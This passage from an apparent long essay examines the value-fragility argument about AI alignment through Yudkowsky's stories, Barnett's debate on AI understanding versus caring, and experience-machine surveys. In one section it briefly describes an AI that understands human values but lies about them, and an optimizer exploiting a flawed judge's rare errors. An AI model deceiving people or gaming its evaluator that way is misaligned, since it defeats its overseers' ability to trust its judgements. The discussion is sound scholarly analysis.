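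### Would other people's values fail too?

Grace also points out that human values cover a range. People would probably still differ after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fell within that range, putting it in charge of the future would be no worse, on average, than putting another human in charge.

Carlsmith turns this into a problem for the fragility claim. If a small difference in values can ruin a future, most people's values might ruin it by most other people's standards. Some of his friends would be content with a single blissful experience repeated forever, or with pleasures unconnected to reality, both of which Yudkowsky gives as examples of futures without value. If the friends still held these views after reflection, they would be little better than paperclip maximizers by Yudkowsky's standards.

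People who agree about nearly everything today could also disagree sharply in extreme cases. A classical utilitarian wants as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while a negative utilitarian cares only about reducing suffering. Both would give to charity and refuse to steal from the poor. But with complete control of the universe, the first would fill it with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians might disagree about exactly which pleasure is best, and each would then see the other's universe as a waste. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning implies that people can trust only themselves, and only as they are now, since even reading a book might change their values slightly.

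Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks plenty of people would make a future far better than paperclips. He uses the conclusion to show that something in the argument needs to change. Supporters of fragility could say that humans would agree after enough reflection, but he calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Or small differences between people might not be disastrous, in which case small differences between people and AIs might not be either. A commenter on his essay similarly objected that if adding powerful beings with different values always made things worse for us, ordinary population growth would too, but few people think they would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than with 8 billion.

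Carlsmith suspects that much of the apparent danger comes from imagining one agent with total control. People have never shared a single set of values, and they live together partly because nobody is strong enough to impose their own. But AI could upset that balance, and a world of many competing AIs might still have no place for humans. Even so, whether a difference in values is disastrous depends partly on how much power the other side has.

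### A machine that can judge but may not care

Grace's optimism depends on training an AI to want what people want, not only to recognise it. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, distinguishes three cases. An AI might understand human values but lie about them or stay silent, it might reliably tell people, when asked, how good any outcome would be, or it might try to bring good outcomes about. He argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, was close to the second case, since it could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person. He did not claim that it cared about good outcomes.

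Barnett says that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger replied that the hard part had always been making an AI care about what people value, not making it understand what they value, as the AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2" does.

Barnett agrees that they expected AI to understand, but he shows that they also expected specifying the right goal to be hard. In a 2016 paper, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task. In a 2017 talk, he called a scene from the film *Fantasia* a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI. In the scene, Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room because its goal left out other things Mickey cared about. These examples support Barnett's account. Bensinger said that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become this good at language so early.

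Barnett thinks the complexity of value now shows only that an AI has to learn human values, because programmers can't write them out. He also thinks it is unreasonable to demand a judge much better than a human one. That demand may be reasonable if another AI searches for whatever the judge rates highest, because a judge that works well for ordinary questions can still be dangerous to optimize for. For example, a judge might be right about 999 plans in 1,000 and wrongly give the remaining one top marks. Someone who asks about ten plans has only about a 1 percent chance of meeting such a mistake. An AI that searches a million plans will find about a thousand of these wrongly rated plans, and they may rank above every good one.

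A year later, Barnett said his wording had been careless and restated his main point, which was that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them, instead of taking them literally to a disastrous extreme, as many people on LessWrong had expected around 2015. One reviewer called the post extremely important but thought the discussion had made essentially no progress. Another thought that nearly everyone had changed their mind between 2007 and 2023 about whether people could safely extract approximate human values, and that some had forgotten doing so.

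The dispute continued in 2025, with posts about the difficulty of alignment still linking to Barnett's. Yudkowsky and Soares argued in their book that year that training would leave an AI with strange preferences of its own, however well it understood ours. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) still treats flawed objectives as a serious problem, but the remedies it discusses include learning the objective from people's comparisons. The main disagreement has shifted from whether a machine can recognise what people value to whether training also makes it want those things, and whether its judgement would stay reliable under a very powerful search.

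### Where the 2009 stories fit

"Failed Utopia #4-2" contains the kind of mistake that Grace compares to a missing nose. Its AI has a fixed, handwritten goal that leaves out people's control over their own lives. With a judge like the one Barnett describes, the AI's maker could have asked whether people would mind losing their families, and would probably have received the right answer. But the judge would not have helped if the AI had been free to ignore that answer.

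The AI may not tamper with Stephen's mind and has to prevent lethal violence. These precautions act as floors, or minimum levels, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem gives no reason to expect unlimited harm. Readers who liked this world were in effect subtracting Stephen's losses from his gains. A reader who calls it nearly worthless has to believe that control over one's life multiplies the value of everything else. It is easier to see it as the kind of future MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, pleasant for its inhabitants but far below the best possible one.

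Adding up good and bad days probably puts the Babyeaters' civilization in *Three Worlds Collide* below an empty universe, so no multiplying rule is needed to reach that result. Their children's welfare has the kind of low floor that the theorem requires, although the Babyeaters know exactly what they are sacrificing. Their civilization also fits the third view in the table, on which one terrible star system can spoil a universe. The Lady 3rd seems to think about human pain similarly, since she won't let even a small part of humanity go on suffering.

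Her offer to humanity divides readers along the lines that Carlsmith describes. Some would gladly live as Superhappies, so the aliens' values can't be far outside the human range, yet the Lord Pilot would rather die than accept them. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of possible moral catastrophes includes both sides' fears: a future of bliss without autonomy or growth, and a future in which people let suffering continue for the sake of autonomy. The True Ending is a catastrophe if the second fear is right.

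Akon treats value as a sum when he expects altered humans to keep most of their value. The Lord Pilot's position fits a multiplying rule better, but he doesn't need one. If human value is the sum of ten equal parts, and bodily pain, embarrassment and heartbreak are three of them, the offer would remove 30 percent of humanity's value. If only the 300 billion people now alive count, that loss is enough to justify destroying Huygens when the chance of keeping the Superhappies out for good is better than about one in eight.

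## Whether the stories persuade by intuition or by argument

Nobody in *Three Worlds Collide* says how much of a human life's value the Superhappies would remove. Readers have to judge that from their own reactions, and Yudkowsky had warned about such reactions more than a year before he published the novella. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, his October 2007 essay, describes the mistake of treating events in a story as observations of what would really happen. He complained that more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, people mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots.

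Yudkowsky didn't think these people believed the films. They seemed to reason as if the events had happened on another planet much like Earth, and to treat the nuclear war in *The Terminator* as a historical precedent. He caught himself doing the same. Someone had argued that the novelist Vernor Vinge didn't expect brain implants to add much to intelligence, because the most advanced character in *Marooned in Realtime* doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about a fictional character as if the character were real.

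He thinks even careful science fiction makes a poor forecast, partly because a novelist can't write "I don't know". In his parody of a story that tries to, the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 percent and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45 percent. A vivid story also tempts people to skip most of the work of forecasting. Picking one future out of 2^100 takes 100 bits of evidence, because each bit halves the number of futures left. After 98 bits, only four remain. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will be like *The Matrix* has skipped to the last four without any evidence that *The Matrix* is one of them.

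An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Yudkowsky could have written "Failed Utopia #4-2" just as easily if every AI with a goal like the one in the story were going to be harmless, so Stephen's misery shouldn't make anyone more confident that such an AI would be dangerous. A blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre similarly points out that the hero of *Flowers for Algernon*, a novel people often cite against enhancing intelligence, suffers because Daniel Keyes wrote him that way.

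### What a story can do without being evidence

Currie points out in *The Moral Psychology of Fiction* (1996) that most fiction is false and that readers generally know this, but most people still think they can learn from it. In *Fictional evidence vs fictional insight* (2010), the cryptographer Wei Dai suggested that one way they could is by gaining insight, by which he mainly meant a hypothesis they had never considered but should take seriously. A mind with unlimited computing power would not need insight, because it would already have considered every hypothesis.

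Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a powerful AI will obey its makers and a 40 percent chance that it will rebel. After reading about Stephen, they notice a third possibility, an AI that does exactly what its maker wrote and ruins people's lives. If they give this 10 percent, the other two fall to 54 and 36. They haven't observed anything new, but their forecast has improved if 10 percent is about right, which they can't learn from the story.

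One of Dai's readers worried that writers choose hypotheses because they are entertaining. The reader argued that in a sane world such ideas would come from serious analysis of the future, and that this distinguishes the paperclip maximizer from the Terminator. Yudkowsky's fictional AIs meet this standard fairly well, since he had argued that such AIs were dangerous before he wrote the stories. Another reader thought his fiction was too obviously ridiculous for anyone to mistake it for evidence. Someone replied that they automatically believed moderately absurd fiction about as much as anything else.

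Introducing a hypothesis is only one use of a story. The table gives four that matter to the argument about human value.

| What the story does | Example | What it needs besides the story |
|---|---|---|
| Shows that an outcome is conceivable | The Babyeaters reason well and still eat their children | Nothing, as long as the description is coherent |
| Gives a counterexample to a rule | Stephen's AI makes people happier without altering their minds | Agreement that the result is bad |
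| Makes an abstract claim clear | The Pebblesorters argue about correct heaps | Nothing |
| Draws out a judgement | The Lady 3rd offers to abolish pain | Some reason to trust the judgement |

The first and third uses need no facts about the real world. The second doesn't either if the rule is supposed to hold in every possible case, because one coherent exception refutes it. But if the rule is only that things usually go well, a single invented exception doesn't refute it, which was roughly Shulman's complaint about the Babyeaters.

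The third use may be the least controversial. As one reader of *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* put it, the easiest way to explain what a cracker is would be to show someone a cracker. Nobody can safely build a paperclip maximizer to show people, so a story has to do instead. The story can explain the idea without giving any reason to expect a paperclip maximizer.

Only the fourth use is a problem, because it depends on facts about people, such as whether their reaction to a scene reflects what they value or only how the author arranged it.

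### Arguments in disguise

Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" in 1980 to criticise John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Dennett thought the example worked by discouraging readers from imagining how complicated those rules would have to be. He used many intuition pumps himself, and he advised people to "turn the knobs", changing one detail after another to see whether the intuition survives. If it disappears when a supposedly irrelevant detail changes, that detail was probably producing it. Readers of "Failed Utopia #4-2" did this when they removed the coercion and found that they had little left to object to.

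The philosopher of science John Norton goes further in *Why Thought Experiments Do Not Transcend Empiricism* (2002), arguing that thought experiments are "ordinary argumentation disguised in a vivid pictorial or narrative form". He holds that thinking alone can't produce new knowledge of the world and can only transform what people already know, so any facts must enter as premises, even if unstated. He limits this claim to science but expects it to apply elsewhere.

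Norton tests his view on pairs of thought experiments with opposite results. One pair concerns a helicopter rotor that pushes down a mass *m* of air every second at speed *v*, which gives a lift of *mv*. Doubling the rotor's radius and halving its rate of turning makes it push down 2*m* of air every second at *v*/2, so the lift is still *mv*. Repeating this forever seems to give an infinitely large rotor that doesn't turn but still lifts. But a stationary finite rotor gives no lift at any size, so enlarging one forever seems to give an infinite rotor with no lift. At least one of these arguments has a false premise or a bad step. Writing them out makes it easier to notice that both assume that what holds at every finite size also holds at infinite size.

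"Failed Utopia #4-2" survives the same treatment quite well:

1. An AI makes people as happy as it can within the limits of 107 precautions.
2. The happiest world within those limits separates the sexes.
3. That world is much worse than another one the AI could have made.
4. So an AI can obey its goal and all its precautions and still produce a world much worse than it could have.

Yudkowsky can stipulate the first two premises because the conclusion is only about what an AI *can* do. The third depends on the reader, and Stephen's grief is meant to support it. A conclusion about real AI would need a further premise, that people are likely to build machines in this way, and no scene could establish that.

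The True Ending of the novella is less persuasive. The crew is right only if the Superhappies' changes are bad enough to justify killing fifteen billion people. One reader of *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* found no argument for this in the novella or in the essays before it. The same reader asked why escaping justified destroying Huygens but not destroying Earth and scattering the colonies, and couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky meant readers to agree with the crew.

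Another reader offered the missing argument for fragility, which is that the Superhappies couldn't remove pain from a human brain without changing anything else. Their first attempt would probably drive people happily insane. The Superhappies would then have to stabilise them, but with no example of a sane, painless human to copy, they would probably steer people toward their own psychology. Removing shame and guilt would release antisocial impulses, which would need more changes. By the end, people would be much more Superhappy than human. The reader had learned the reasons for this argument from Yudkowsky's essays. The reader thought the novella alone made the humans look closed-minded and trigger-happy, and suggested adding a second part to the Normal Ending in which the changes go wrong in this way.

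Philosophers have raised several objections to Norton's view. *Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments* (2016) argues that by his own empiricist standards, logical form can't justify any thought experiment. The philosopher Tamar Gendler had objected to an earlier version of his theory in 1998, using an example from Galileo. Aristotle's followers held that heavier bodies fall faster. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. On their view, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the two together should also fall faster than the heavy one alone, because they weigh more.

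Norton can restate this as an argument that ends in a contradiction. Gendler replied that a stubborn Aristotelian could escape that argument, for example by denying that there is always a fact about whether two tied stones are one body or two. But it is hard to picture the stones and still believe that their speed depends on how we count them. She thought that imagining the scene lets people use practical knowledge they have never put into words, and that the scene loses some of its force when it is reduced to a list of premises.

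Yudkowsky makes a similar point about skills. He quotes one of his stories, in which a teacher asks a student how long various decisions take. The student keeps answering "less than a second", until the teacher asks how long it takes to change your mind and that answer is wrong. Yudkowsky doubts that any abstract argument could give a reader the same experience of resisting a pattern.

Gendler's point also seems plausible for Stephen, because most married readers know something about what losing a spouse would be like that they couldn't state as premises. Her point supports the Superhappy story much less. Nobody has lived in a society without pain, embarrassment or heartbreak, so readers have no such knowledge to draw on.

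### Slaves, sweatshops and dust specks

Yudkowsky goes further in *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?*, where he calls Harriet Beecher Stowe's 1852 novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin* a valid argument against slavery as well as a persuasive one. On his theory, sympathy helps determine what people mean by "right", so a novel that makes readers feel what a slave feels engages their morality directly, and for some people it might be the only argument that could. He adds that if the slaves had had no feelings, the book would have deceived anyone it moved. This fits Norton's account, because the novel works as an argument only if a premise about the world is true.

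A commenter called Yvain disagreed, arguing that feeling sorry for someone who suffers because of a policy doesn't prove the policy wrong. Yvain imagined an equally moving novel about a girl who dies after working in a sweatshop. It would make a good point, but it could also make it hard for readers to weigh anything else. "Failed Utopia #4-2" is open to the same complaint, because Yudkowsky shows Stephen vomiting but doesn't show anyone recovering from cancer.

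Yudkowsky thought abstract argument was, if anything, easier to abuse than fiction. Anybody can write the sentence "Slavery is good for the slave", but a believable story in which it is true would be much harder to write, because readers would notice the gaps. He granted that stories convey large numbers badly. Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, once joined a debate about whether it is worse to torture one person or to put a speck of dust in the eyes of an unimaginably large number of people. Armstrong wrote a short story about the torture victim. Yudkowsky replied that the proper answer would be an equally unimaginable number of stories about dust specks, and tried to post a thousand lines reading "DUST SPECK", but the mailing software blocked them. One later reader said, apparently seriously, that this had pushed them towards choosing the torture.

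The people of Huygens have the same disadvantage as the people who get dust specks in their eyes, because nearly all of the fifteen billion dead exist only as a number, while Yudkowsky gives the crew names, jobs and last words.

Hanson (2009) worried more generally that, because people's moral beliefs are inconsistent, a good writer can move them by choosing which dilemmas they consider and in what order. He expected that Yudkowsky had chosen dilemmas that favoured his own beliefs, and saw no reason to think those beliefs better than other novelists'. He would rather read academic philosophers, who make their arguments explicit. Yudkowsky answered that he had presented the Superhappies' case in the best possible light. One reader agreed, but thought the Normal Ending was not presented as well. It gets one chapter, which the reader found a fairly dull account of how horrible everyone thought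 the future would be, while the True Ending gets two chapters of inventive detail.

Hanson replied that readers have to decide how far to trust authors in general, and that they can't relax just because one author has been careful. He also doubted that *Uncle Tom's Cabin* had converted many slaveholders, and suspected that novels like it mostly showed readers which way fashionable opinion was moving.

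### How steady are the judgements?

Philosophers have tested one judgement of this kind on real people. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted while you floated in a tank, believing it was real. He expected most people to refuse it, and many philosophers took the refusal as proof that pleasure isn't the only thing that makes a life go well. Yudkowsky relies on much the same judgement in *Value is Fragile*, in his example of the mind that feels as if it is making great discoveries but makes none.

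For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), Weijers gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven versions of the question. Of the 79 who got Nozick's version, 84 percent preferred reality. But people often prefer whatever they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. Felipe De Brigard had tried to expose this bias in 2010 by asking students to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he told some students nothing about their real lives, and told others that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail or millionaire artists in Monaco.

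Weijers wanted a version that favoured neither side, so he asked what would be best for a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed that half far more. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) then changed Boris's story so that he would be equally happy either way. Weijers later returned to Nozick's question with American adults he recruited online. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) also tried a version in which the person's family and friends had all entered machines of their own.

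| Version | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's question | 79 students | 16% |
| Already inside, real life unknown | 24 students | 46% |
| Already inside, really in prison | 24 students | 87% |
| Already inside, really a millionaire artist | 24 students | 50% |
| Boris, happier in the machine | 77 students | 55% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | 81 online workers | 10% |
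| An updated version of Nozick's question | 140 online workers | 42% |
| The same, with family and friends in machines | 101 online workers | 68% |

De Brigard's groups were so small that each percentage could easily be wrong by 20 points, and the gap between 46 and 50 percent is a single student. Weijers's comparison is more informative because he changed one thing at a time. Removing distractions, such as worries about the machine breaking down, raised the share choosing the machine by 16 points. Asking about a stranger added 12 points, and saying that Boris already divided his life between the machine and reality added another 12. So only part of the change came from the status quo. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still offers status quo bias and risk aversion as reasons to doubt that people value reality itself.

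The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that about a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's survey gave reasons that contradicted the scenario, so they weren't answering the question it posed. A 2018 study by Guido Löhr found that philosophers made this sort of mistake about as often as other people and were only slightly more consistent across different versions of the scenario.

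Rowland's result suggests that most people do value reality. An objection raised in the encyclopedia is that he didn't let anyone answer that the two lives were equally good, but he did ask people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality thought it made no difference. A more serious limitation is that when the two lives are equally happy, even a tiny preference for reality would decide the choice. Once the machine offered Boris much more pleasure, a small majority chose it for him. Those people can't think that losing contact with reality destroys nearly all of a life's value, as the fragility claim would require if contact with reality were one of the values that can't be left out. But they were judging what was best for one man, and they might object more strongly if nobody anywhere were in touch with reality.

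The large effect of family and friends suggests that people resist the machine partly because they are reluctant to leave particular people behind, as with Stephen and Helen.

Someone could reverse the novella the way De Brigard reversed the machine. Imagine a human species that has never known pain, and aliens who offer to introduce broken bones and broken hearts because they make art and love deeper. If 80 percent of readers refused to give up pain in Yudkowsky's version, and 80 percent of the same readers refused to accept it in this one, at least 60 percent would have refused both, defending whatever they started with. One reader of *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* was nearly in the position of these humans, having never needed stitches or had a broken heart. The reader didn't feel that anything was missing and saw no practical benefit in suffering.

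### What stories do to beliefs

Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) ran four experiments, with between 69 and 274 people each, on how absorption in a story affects what readers believe. In one story, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The more absorbed people were, the more their beliefs about the world agreed with the story, and the fewer false notes they found in it. In the last experiment, some readers got instructions that made them less absorbed, and their beliefs moved less. Labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference. Yudkowsky feared much the same thing when he wrote that telling people about fictional evidence doesn't stop them from relying on it.

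Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard (2016) combined many such studies. Across 37 of them, with 7,376 people, there was a modest correlation of 0.17 between encountering a story and holding beliefs that agreed with it. If the beliefs follow a bell curve, the average reader would agree with the story more than about 63 percent of non-readers do. The effects on attitudes and intentions were about the same size. These figures show that stories persuade people, but not whether they do so for good reasons, since a false story could produce the same correlation as a true one.

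Readers of Yudkowsky's fiction reported moving both towards and away from his views. One anonymous reader agreed with him more after *Three Worlds Collide* and took this as "a sign of manipulation and not of rationality", comparing it to the effect of Ayn Rand's novels. Another, who had preferred the Superhappy ending, said the story had nudged them further that way. A third felt drawn to the Superhappies by an instinct for cooperation, but doubted they would act on that instinct in real life. Some early readers of "Failed Utopia #4-2" said they found the ideas easier to understand as a story, while others defended the world it describes.

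One reader who disagreed with destroying Huygens thought the novella might turn newcomers against Yudkowsky's way of reasoning. If careful reasoning leads to killing fifteen billion people, they might decide the reasoning is wrong. A story can't prevent this, because readers encounter the method and the conclusion together and can choose which to reject.

These comments can't show how common each reaction was, because they come from people who cared enough to write, many of whom had already read the essays. They also don't separate understanding an idea from believing it. An experiment could do both by giving some people "Failed Utopia #4-2" and others a one-page summary with the same premises but without Stephen, then asking everyone to explain the danger and estimate how likely it is. If the story's readers explained the danger better, the story would have made the argument clearer, but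 if they only thought the danger more likely, they would be treating Stephen as evidence.
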